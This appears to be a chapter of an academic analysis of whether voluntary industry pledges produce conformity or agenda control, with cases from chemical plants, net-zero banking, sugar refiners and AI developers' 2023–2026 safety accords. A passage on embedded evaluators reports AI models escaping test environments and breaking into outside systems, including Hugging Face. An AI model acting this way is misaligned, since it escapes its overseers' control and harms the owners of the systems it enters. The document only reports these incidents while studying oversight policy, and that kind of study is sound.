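Much of this material exists. The computer subcommittees kept emails and ballots, and 3GPP keeps successive drafts and the outcome of each proposal. Ranganathan and colleagues combined the tone of many firms' emails before comparing it with a ballot. That makes sense for a study of consensus, but it hides which firms changed sides. Researchers could instead match each firm's emails to its own later votes, much as studies of Congress compare whip counts with floor votes. They would also have to compare the drafts, because a firm may have changed sides after the proposal improved rather than because of pressure.

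The emails would be less reliable than a whip count in one respect. Firms send them to the whole committee, so a firm that wants a concession may exaggerate its objections. If it later voted yes, it would appear to have given in.

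## Evidence from voluntary industry pledges

Conformity requires members to do something they would not have done alone, but a firm can vote for a standard or sign a pledge without changing its behaviour. Voluntary industry programmes are a good place to look for conformity because researchers can often compare members' behaviour, such as how much they pollute or whom they lend to, with that of firms outside the programme.

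### Comparing members with non-members

Suppose the firms in a pollution pledge cut their emissions from 100 tonnes a year to 80. If similar firms outside the pledge went from 50 tonnes to 40 over the same period, both groups cut by 20%, and the pledge probably made no difference. Researchers call this comparison difference-in-differences because they subtract one group's percentage change from the other's. They have to assume that, without the pledge, members' emissions would have changed at the same rate as non-members'.

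That assumption can easily be wrong, because firms choose whether to join. A company that already plans to cut its emissions loses little by signing, and the pledge gets credit for cuts the company would have made anyway. A company with a bad record may join to benefit from the other members' reputation. Economists call this adverse selection, and *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists it among the main challenges for such programmes. If companies with bad records also find it harder to improve, the pledge will look less effective than it is.

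The design also measures an average, so it can miss members moving closer together, as they would if they conformed to a median. If one firm tests its products for 20 days and another for 60, and both move to 40, the average stays at 40 even though each firm has changed by 20 days. Finding no average effect therefore doesn't rule out conformity to an exact rule. It is better evidence against conformity to a minimum, which can push members in only one direction.

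### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. Five years later the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care, a set of codes that every member had to adopt. The codes contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on emissions. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, so it could in principle meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper.

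King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. There were 130 members in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted emissions by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

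The firms that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than the rest. They also polluted more than expected for their size and line of business. The next table is calculated from King and Lenox's estimates of how fast firms cut their total emissions each year. Each figure is the difference in percentage points from non-members before the programme, adjusted for size and other characteristics.

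| | 1987–1989 | 1990–1996 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-members | 0 | 10.8 | +10.8 |
| Members | −1.9 | −0.2 | +1.7 |

Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but members' pace of improvement hardly changed after they adopted the Responsible Care codes, while non-members began improving considerably faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to the firms that had not joined. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the programme's effect on the industry as a whole, but it still gives no sign that members changed their conduct.

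King and Lenox also compared firms with themselves, before and after they joined or left, to control for lasting differences between members and other firms. In this comparison, members' improvement relative to their sectors was no longer significantly slower. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, point out that this result depends on the few plants whose membership changed and on unreliable production figures. A plant whose output fell by 20% might report the ratio of its new output to its old as 0.8, 8 or 80.

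They dealt with self-selection by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. In their example, regulators force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Meeting Responsible Care's requirements then costs Dow less, so it is more likely to join. If it does, its Louisiana plant becomes a member's plant for reasons unrelated to conditions there. A researcher can use this kind of outside pressure, known as an instrument, to estimate how membership affects plants like the one in Louisiana.

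Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of progress. The estimate would be too high if, for example, Dow responded to pressure in New Jersey by moving dirty production to Louisiana. But pollution intensity, which adjusts for the size of a plant's operations, rose by almost as much (15.1%), so extra production is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

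The same two economists reached the opposite result for accidents. They estimated that membership prevented between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, depending on the method. The higher figure rests on the assumption that regulatory pressure over pollution affects accidents only by making firms more likely to join, which may not hold if new pollution equipment also makes plants safer. One possible reason for the difference between the accident and emissions results is that a company pays for much of the damage when its own plant explodes, so it benefits from following advice on preventing explosions, whereas cutting emissions mostly benefits other people.

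On pollution, Responsible Care looks like a pledge to do only what members were already willing to do, and neither model fits it well. Members did not have to move towards the association's median, because the codes did not define a level of emissions. The programme may still have affected an agenda outside the association. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite Givel, who used the association's previously confidential documents to argue that the programme's main purpose was to stave off regulation.

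Weak requirements would also explain why the membership was stable, since a company has little reason to quit over a rule that does not constrain it. King and Lenox found little evidence that the kinds of firms in the programme changed after 1990, or that cleaner companies left to avoid association with dirtier ones.

### Whether the banks changed their lending

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance launched in April 2021. Its members promised to align their lending and investments with net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. Each had 18 months to set interim targets for 2030 or sooner, starting with the sectors where it could make the most difference. In *Business as Usual*, Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024) call the alliance one of the strictest climate initiatives for banks, if not the strictest.

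Among 331 European banking groups, they compared 34 members of the alliance with the rest. Here too, the members were not typical. They had average assets of about €446 billion, against about €30 billion for the other banks. Before the alliance existed, 1.39% of their lending went to mining, which includes oil and gas, against 0.47% for the others. Members' environmental, social and governance ratings rose by more than half a grade after they joined.

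A simple comparison of lending would not separate the pledge's effect from everything else that affects a bank's business. Suppose a member's lending to oil companies falls by 10% and its lending to everyone else by 4%, while a non-member's falls by 9% and 3%. Oil lending fell by six points more than other lending at both banks, so the pledge had no separate effect. Sastry and colleagues used this triple comparison. In their preferred version, they also compared how much different banks lent to the same borrower, to separate a bank's decision to lend less from a fall in the borrower's demand for credit.

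An earlier version of *Business as Usual* reported that member banks had reduced credit to the sectors they targeted, but that other banks had reduced it by a similar amount. Anyone who looked only at the members would have concluded that the pledge was working.

| What members might have done | What Sastry and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Lent less to targeted sectors | No effect, with cuts above 2.7% ruled out |
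| Lent less to mining worldwide | No effect, with cuts above 4% ruled out |
| Charged targeted sectors more | No effect, with increases above 0.05 percentage points ruled out |
| Avoided new borrowers in targeted sectors | Members became about 3 percentage points more likely to take them on |
| Financed more renewable power | No significant difference from other banks |
| Persuaded borrowers to set climate targets | Borrowers no more likely to set them |

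Companies that borrowed from members did not cut their measured emissions by more than other companies either. The main limitation is that the lending data end in 2023, two years after most of these banks joined, and the first targets were for 2030. A bank could have planned to make its cuts later, but it would then have had no obvious reason to take on more borrowers in the sectors it planned to leave.

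Members did conform in what they announced. Of the 34 banks, 24 had set targets, and most of the other ten had joined late. But the banks' lending did not change. Responsible Care's pollution record followed the same pattern, although the banks' pledge was more detailed and outside bodies were due to check the targets.

### Departures and the alliance's median

The alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Its last two years provide a rough test of the prediction from the invented product-testing example that when members at one end of an alliance leave, the median shifts towards the other end.

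In March 2024 the members voted to tighten their rules. UNEP FI (2024), the United Nations finance programme that ran the secretariat, announced that for the first time targets would have to cover capital markets business, such as arranging bond issues for clients. The six largest American banks left between December 2024 and early January 2025, and Canada's largest banks followed. Trade Treasury Payments counts 18 departures between October 2024 and July 2025.

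Nobody has scored these banks by ambition, but the American banks were probably among the less ambitious members. Some banks had threatened to leave in 2022 over strict targets for phasing out coal, oil and gas. The American banks' exit should therefore have raised the median level of ambition slightly. If the 18 least ambitious of 150 banks leave, the middle of the ranking moves up by only nine places.

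In April 2025 the remaining members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA) voted to loosen its rules. *NZBA resets mandate amid high-profile member exits* (King, 2025) reports that 90% of participating banks approved. Members no longer had to align their targets with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. ESG Dive quotes the new wording as "well below 2 [degrees Celsius], striving for 1.5°C". Leasing Life's *Net zero banks turn their back on crucial 1.5ºC climate target* adds that members, who previously had to set targets or explain why they hadn't, were now only recommended to set them, and that the new requirement on capital markets was dropped.

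Departures alone cannot explain this reversal. If the rules differ only in strictness, a bank that preferred the tighter 2024 rules to the earlier ones would also prefer the 2024 rules to anything weaker than the earlier ones. If a majority held that view in 2024 and the reluctant banks then left, that majority should have become a larger share of the members. Either the remaining banks' preferences had changed, or they did not vote for the rule they liked best. They may have hoped that a looser rule would prevent further departures, which is how Berga and colleagues expect members to vote when others can leave.

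One departure does fit the simple model, that of Triodos, a Dutch ethical lender. BusinessGreen's *Net Zero Banking Alliance votes 'overwhelmingly' to loosen requirements* reports that Triodos left on the day of the announcement in protest at the weaker rules. The rules had moved too far from what Triodos wanted, and the alliance lost one of its most ambitious members.

Political and legal pressure explains the American exits better than distance from the rule does. House Republicans accused climate alliances of collusion in June 2024, and some lawmakers alleged that membership broke competition law. The largest American banks left within weeks of each other after Donald Trump's election victory. If each bank had left when the rule became too strict for it, the exits would probably have been more spread out over time and across countries. According to Trellis' *With the NZBA in limbo, banks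 risk zombie net zero targets*, all the banks that left except Wells Fargo appeared to be keeping their own net-zero pledges. They may have objected to belonging to the alliance more than to its goal, although a pledge that does not affect lending is easy to keep.

The alliance's chair gave another reason for loosening the rules, saying that the new ones better reflected the slow pace of change in the wider economy (Furness, *Net Zero Banking Alliance drops 1.5 target*, 2025). *Banks retreat from climate change commitments* (Currency, 2025) attributes the retreat more to the continuing profitability of fossil fuels than to politics. Slow economic change and fossil fuel profits would affect every member, including those that stayed, so they fit the 90% vote better than threats against American banks do, but they do not explain why so many banks left at the same time.

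The alliance closed even after it loosened its rules. In August 2025 its Steering Group paused the alliance's activities and asked members to vote on replacing it with guidance that any bank could use, as UNEP FI (2025) announced. The members agreed, and the alliance stopped operating on October 3. The Steering Group had some control over the agenda because it drafted the proposal, but that control would have changed the outcome only if the proposal left out an option that most members preferred to closing. UNEP FI still publishes the guidance, but no bank is required to follow it.

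### The Sugar Institute

American cane-sugar refiners had kept a much closer watch on one another. In *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (2001), David Genesove and Wallace Mullin used detailed notes of weekly meetings to study the Sugar Institute, which the refiners founded in 1927. Its members refined nearly all of the country's cane sugar, so Genesove and Mullin had few outsiders to compare them with and relied on what members told each other and what they then did.

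The Institute's members agreed to standardise their terms of sale and announce prices openly, so that a refiner who secretly offered a customer a better deal would be easier to catch. The Institute did not fix prices or output, but Genesove and Mullin conclude that these rules raised prices. At the meetings, refiners worked out how the rules applied to new situations, explained actions that might otherwise look like cheating, and decided whether anyone had cheated. Some refiners cheated, but the others' retaliation was limited.

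The refiners changed their conduct, so this pledge had more effect than the chemical industry's pollution code or the banks' promises. Each refiner gained from uniform terms as long as its rivals kept to them, so this was not conformity in Krehbiel's sense. Nor was it agenda control, because the refiners achieved their aim by changing how they sold sugar, not by keeping a question from being decided.

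### Audits, sanctions and expulsion

The refiners could enforce their rules on each other partly because a secret discount was a clear breach. It is harder to judge whether a member has broken a pledge by reducing waste slowly, or by lending to an oil company that promises to become cleaner. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business article on King's research, lists impartial evaluation as one feature of effective programmes, along with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation.

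Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory from 2005, which tested whether evaluation works by itself. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable effect of certification on members' emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no detectable effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. A company can pass an audit of the required management practices and still pollute as much as before if those practices don't specify a level of emissions.

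Penalties were weak in both the chemical and the banking programmes. The chemical association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled none by the time of King and Lenox's study. One board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The banking alliance could remove a bank that failed to report its progress, but Sastry and colleagues thought it unclear whether a bank faced any sanction for missing its targets. These cases therefore provide no evidence on how a credible threat of expulsion would affect members.

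Competition law is one reason for the weak penalties. King and Lenox note that it often limits how far an association can punish members who break a collective agreement. When the Supreme Court ruled against the Sugar Institute in 1936, it objected less to refiners announcing their prices openly than to the steps they took to hold each other to those prices. American lawmakers also used competition law against the banks, according to Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025). Rivals who want a binding pledge may therefore need somebody else to enforce it.

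American nuclear power companies had such an enforcer. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which Joseph Rees judged highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute inspected its members and twice passed its findings to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies than the chemical industry and less competition between them, so the threat of a shutdown may not fully explain the institute's success.

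Comparing members with non-members would not settle the matter. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe that in concentrated industries nearly every firm usually joins a programme at the same time, which leaves researchers with no comparable non-members. Programmes that firms are free to stay out of are the easiest to evaluate, but they may also have the least power over their members.

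## Evidence from AI developers' shared safety commitments

There are few leading AI developers, and most of them sign the same pledges, so there are hardly any similar companies that did not sign to compare them with. Who drafted the pledges, who signed them and what the companies did next are partly on record, but conformity or agenda control can only be inferred from that record.

### Pledges from 2023 to 2025

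In July 2023 the Biden administration announced the *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, made by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised, among other things, to let outsiders test their models before release, report publicly on what the models could do, and protect the models' weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to copy a model. That month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to conduct safety research and share information.

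At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks stating which levels of risk they would not accept and how they would stay below them. *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe* (Olson) contrasts the specific testing commitments companies made at Seoul and at the earlier Bletchley Park summit with the vague statement from the Paris summit in February 2025.

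Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues could score only what companies disclosed, and a company that guards its weights well may prefer not to describe how, so the low average partly reflects secrecy.

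The study has no comparison group of companies that did not sign, so even a high score would not show that the pledge had changed anything. The scores are still evidence against full conformity to a common minimum, which would have brought every company close to 100% on whatever it could safely disclose.

The Seoul frameworks varied just as much. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded 12 of them against 65 criteria and scored them from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. The developers had conformed by publishing frameworks, much as the banking alliance's members had by setting targets, but they had not adopted one another's stronger provisions.

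### The calls to slow down

In September 2026 the heads of several rival AI developers publicly called for pacing, which means slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

Amodei set out the most detailed plan. He proposed common safety standards for the leading developers, limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and coordination with the help of the US and other democratic governments. He also proposed that developers give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this last step without waiting for others, and Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

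Demis Hassabis, who then headed Google's AI laboratory, also supported the call, according to Business Today. The outlet also relayed a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing an industry standards body. Altman reportedly told employees that the companies would have to create it without relying on the US government to lead. Such a body would have been a coalition with its own agenda, and it could have started without the developers most opposed to pacing.

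Two of those opponents soon signed a White House accord. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought each laboratory should set its own pace, and in an August phone call with President Trump he had argued against an independent regulator modelled on the non-profit body that oversees American securities brokers. *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*, a Vietnamese account that draws on Politico, reports both positions. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia rejected calls for a pause. He called his rivals' fears a "distraction" and said laboratories should answer for any damage their AI agents cause, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*.

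### What the accord contains

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk signed for their own companies, Sundar Pichai for Google and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* reproduces most of the text, in which the companies commit to "four layers of controls and audits" and agree to meet regularly on standards. The table compares each provision with what companies had already done or promised and with what some signatories had wanted.

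| Accord | Earlier practice or promise | What some signatories had wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on capabilities and alignment, including unintended hacking | Developers' own tests, and the frameworks promised at Seoul | Safety standards common to all leading developers |
| An internal team that checks the controls | Hard for outsiders to establish | No specific public request |
| An external auditor or evaluator | Outside testing promised in 2023 | Evaluators with continuing access like an employee's |
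| An independent committee of the board | OpenAI's board had a safety committee from 2024 | No specific public request |
| Regular meetings on standards | The Frontier Model Forum, since 2023 | A standards body |
| Laws "over time" | The 2023 pledges were meant to last until regulation replaced them | A federal framework, and limits on the rate of progress |

Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord sets no penalties or timeline and leaves open the choice of auditor and testing method. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people.

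Much of the content was not new. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, an Associated Press report carried by WSVN, notes that companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised to. The accord may still have required more of particular companies. Checking this would take 24 comparisons, one for each of the four layers at each of the six signatories, and the public record settles only a few of them. OpenAI already had a board committee, for example, but xAI may have needed to create one. Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, so rules for companies that train frontier models (the most capable ones) are probably less of a burden to it than to Anthropic.

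The starting point is also uncertain because some of the accord's provisions may repeat what the government had agreed with developers a few weeks earlier. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that met officials at the White House in early August. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration then finished a voluntary framework for developers of frontier models but declined to publish it.

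The accord's omissions are clearer, as it has no binding rule and no provision on the pace of development. In June, OpenAI had published a blueprint for a federal framework, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines provision by provision. At that month's G7 summit, Altman said AI safety should not be left to technology companies (SecurityWeek). Amodei wanted regulation and limits on speed. The accord's opening principle, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", is much closer to Zuckerberg's position than to Altman's or Amodei's.

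### Whether the signatories followed their median

Four of the six companies had a leader on record in favour of slowing down (Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and, if Hassabis spoke for the company, Google), and the other two had a leader who opposed it. Both middle positions therefore belong to companies that favoured slowing down. If members had acted as the median member would, the accord should have contained at least a modest limit on pace.

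Suppose the six developers would like to wait 0, 0, 2, 3, 4 and 6 months before training each much stronger model, and each would sign a common minimum wait up to one month longer than it prefers. These invented numbers illustrate how much the outcome depends on who drafts the text.

| How the companies decide | Common minimum |
|---|---|
| All six conform to their median | 2.5 months |
| All six must sign, and the most cautious company drafts | 1 month |
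| All six must sign, and a company that prefers no wait drafts | None |
| Only the four cautious companies take part, all must sign, and the most cautious drafts | 3 months |

The accord does not mention pace, which fits the third row. This would also fit the second row if the reluctant companies would accept no wait at all, because then even the most cautious drafter could not get them to agree to one. To tell whether the omission reflects agenda control or the least willing member's limit, we would need to know what Meta and Nvidia would have accepted if someone else had written the text.

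A signature from a company that wanted more is not evidence of conformity either. The four layers are minimums, so Anthropic could sign and still do everything it had planned. Amodei told reporters that the pact was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

Signing might have had a downside for Anthropic if the accord made legislation less likely. Basu writes that the accord formalised self-regulation as Washington's response to a run of safety failures, and the Trump adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Critics of the chemical industry made a similar charge against Responsible Care. But on the day of the signing, Trump promised never to stifle the technology and rejected calls for guardrails, so the White House was already unlikely to pursue federal rules that the accord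 could displace.

### Who held the agenda

Zuckerberg appears to have written the first draft. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in the week before the signing. Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and they discussed concerns about regulating AI (NDTV, *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact*, 2026). Zuckerberg then talked to Huang about principles that the large developers could accept, and sent a draft to other executives before they met Trump for lunch. Huang gathered support for the draft.

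Stan (2026), in *'This is a start'*, adds that Politico confirmed this account with five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. The two signatories most opposed to coordinated pacing therefore had the earliest known influence over what the accord would cover. This is the best evidence of agenda control in the AI record, though it comes from anonymous sources and the drafts are not public.

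The drafter here seems to have come from one end of the group, whereas the party leaders in Cox and McCubbins's theory act for the coalition's median member. This looks more like a single member using positive agenda control against the median. That would work only if the other members preferred a weak accord to none and could not easily change the draft. They had the draft before the lunch, so they may have been able to ask for changes.

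The provisions on external audits and future laws suggest that Zuckerberg did not get exactly what he wanted, since a company that opposes an independent regulator has no obvious reason to offer either. They could be concessions to Anthropic and OpenAI, or officials may have added them. They may also have required little of the companies, since each can find its own auditor and nobody has proposed a date for the laws.

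Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Since the accord could go ahead without two of the largest technology companies, it did not formally require everyone's consent, and the least willing company could limit it only if the others thought that company indispensable. Zuckerberg told reporters that he wanted an accord "that the whole industry could come to", which implies a low common standard, although he preferred that standard anyway.

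The accord is harder to interpret because the government convened the meeting, helped with the text and signed the result. Two weeks earlier, President Trump had dismissed fears about AI as a hoax. Even if all six companies had wanted a limit on pace, they might have left it out to get him to sign. In that case, the gatekeeper was outside the coalition, and the omission would be little evidence of how its members dealt with one another.

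Anthropic also had its own reasons not to refuse the president. In June the administration had applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. To repair relations with the government, a developer in that position might sign a text it considered inadequate, even if no other company cared whether it signed.

### A second text with different signatories

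The White House could exclude pacing from its own agreement, but it could not stop the same companies from agreeing to more elsewhere. Altman had said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France led, gave developers another opportunity six weeks later, on November 9.

Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the signatories named by the Canadian prime minister's office. The countries are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society organisations also signed.

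Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies on both lists. Microsoft signed in Paris after declining in Washington. Google, Meta, and the US and Chinese governments did not sign, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes. Nvidia, xAI and Amazon are also missing from the list. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary attended, but attending did not mean signing. The declaration remains open to new signatories.

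ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the commitments in enough detail to compare them with those in the accord.

| Subject | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment | An auditor or evaluator for each company | Qualified independent experts, within a common framework |
| Publication | Not part of the four layers | Capabilities, limitations and known risks, with non-sensitive test results in a shared public repository |
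| Serious incidents | Each company fixes its own problems | Early warnings and incident reports |
| Stopping a model | Not part of the four layers | Mechanisms to interrupt its operation |
| Oversight within the company | A team to check controls, and a board committee | Stronger internal oversight |
| Pace of development | No limit | No limit |

The Paris Call involves more disclosure and cooperation. One explanation is that Meta, Google, Nvidia and xAI were not there to oppose these terms. Similarly, in the product-testing example, an alliance can adopt a stricter rule after its least cautious members leave, without anyone conforming. But governments also helped write the Paris Call, and they may care more about publication than companies do.

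The last row of the table is harder to explain by the other companies' absence. Anthropic and OpenAI had both called for a slower pace, and the two accord signatories who had most clearly opposed one were not party to the Paris Call, yet its text contains no limit. Zuckerberg's draft therefore cannot be the whole reason that no joint commitment covers pacing. Mistral and Cohere, which are trying to catch up with larger rivals, may have been reluctant, and the governments also wanted wider use of AI. Alternatively, Anthropic and OpenAI may have been unwilling to accept a limit that did not bind Google, Meta and xAI.

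The Paris Call also does little to force conformity. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the Call promises outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common risk limits. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* that he had nothing against the content, but that it would never work without regulators to follow up.

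### When a rival lowers its safeguards

Some developers' safety frameworks make their conduct depend on what rivals do. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company may reduce the safeguards it requires if it confirms that another developer has released a system with similarly dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

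Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar provision. In February 2026 the company revised the policy to distinguish the measures it would take by itself from those it thought the whole industry should take.

These clauses work differently from a median rule, although they too allow one company to move towards another. Suppose five developers with equally capable models have safeguards at 20, 50, 60, 70 and 90 on a scale where higher means stricter. If all five conformed to the median, the developer at 90 would relax to 60 and the one at 20 would tighten to 60. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the developer at 90 could in principle relax to just above 20 if it judged that this would hardly raise the overall risk, and the developer at 20 would not have to move.

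The reference point is thus the least careful capable rival, wherever the median lies. This resembles Underdal's law of the least ambitious program, except that the reluctant company does not need a veto or even need to take part in the negotiations. A developer that used the clause could still be acting on its own preferences. It may want strict safeguards only while they reduce the total risk, and think them pointless once a rival has released the same capability without them.

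### How embedded evaluators spread

The most promising sign of conformity is that OpenAI followed Anthropic in letting outside evaluators work inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given access similar to an employee's to six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay in publication.

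The accord cannot have been the original cause, because Amodei made the commitment and Altman promised to follow about two weeks before the accord existed. The accord may have made it harder for either company to back out, but its third layer requires only an external auditor or evaluator, who need not have a desk or a badge.

Imitation explains the sequence more simply, because it doesn't require anyone to defer to a coalition. Once Anthropic had offered this access, OpenAI would have looked less careful if it hadn't done the same, and it could learn from Anthropic's experience. Krehbiel's objection also applies, because the two companies may have wanted outside evaluation for the same reasons and taken different amounts of time to arrange it.

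Anthropic and OpenAI were also under pressure after their models entered other organisations' computer systems. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems after reaching the internet from test environments. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Meta also disclosed a testing incident. If pressure from such incidents is the main reason companies adopt embedded evaluators, Meta can be expected to adopt them too, whether or not other signatories do. The next adopters should instead be the companies that compete most directly with Anthropic and OpenAI on their reputation for safety if the main reason is imitation.

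Conformity would instead predict that a company which did not want embedded evaluators would accept them because most of the coalition had them. So far only two of the six signatories have adopted them, so there is no median practice for the others to conform to.

A comparison with companies that did not sign would help only a little. Suppose that, among the six signatories and two non-signatories, Microsoft and Amazon, only Anthropic and OpenAI have embedded evaluators. Both are signatories, but two companies picked at random from the eight would both be signatories about 54% of the time (15 in 28). If five signatories and neither non-signatory adopted the practice, the corresponding chance would be about 11%. It would fall to 3.6% only if all six signatories and neither non-signatory did so. Even that would prove little, because companies that want evaluators are more likely to sign a text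 that mentions them.

### What would serve as a whip count

All of these comparisons depend on what executives said in public, which is a weak guide to what their companies want. In September Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and in its leaked prospectus it warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies warn investors about risks partly for legal protection. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could make confident decisions about safety, while the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Vice President JD Vance suspected that the companies calling for regulation expected to profit from it. Zuckerberg and Huang had an interest in pleasing a president who had ruled out restrictions.

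The day before the accord, OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman said the company's pacing sometimes included not training a model at all. Giving up a release or a training run is better evidence that a company prefers caution than signing an accord is, although a company might also halt a release because the model would embarrass it.

To produce a record comparable to a whip count, a neutral party would need to question each company privately before anyone circulated a draft. For each provision the group might consider, the neutral party would ask whether the company would adopt it alone and whether it would adopt it if its rivals did. It would later compare the answers with what the company did.

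| Would adopt it alone | Would adopt it if rivals did | What later adoption would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The company did what it already wanted |
| No | Yes | Coordination solved a competitive problem |
| No | No | The company conformed, gave way to outside pressure or received something in return |

Only the last row could reveal conformity in Krehbiel's sense, and only if the neutral party also knew about side payments and threats from government. The same answers would help to identify agenda control. If five of the six signatories had privately supported a short wait provided that all six observed it, but the draft left it out, somebody had kept a popular provision off the agenda. If Meta had said it would refuse any text that included a wait, the least willing member's limit would explain the omission, regardless of who wrote the draft.

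Developers might slant their answers, as members of Congress sometimes do when their whips poll them. Successive drafts would help check those answers, because the changes a company requested show what it was prepared to argue for. At least one draft of the accord circulated among the executives before the lunch, so their email may already contain part of this record.

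## Whether an agreement to slow AI development would hold

Neither the White House accord nor the Paris Call limits how fast developers may build more capable models. Such a limit would burden most developers more than audits or incident reports do, because a company that kept to it while its rivals did not could lose its customers to them. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when two profit-seeking developers would slow down without a government forcing them to. Whether American developers may lawfully agree to slow down is a separate question.

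### A race between two developers

Each of the two firms in the model chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment, and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, so a racing firm's capability grows faster than the threshold, while that of a firm moving at speed g grows at the same rate. No disaster can happen while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may happen at any time, at a rate that stays the same or rises as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm was ahead.

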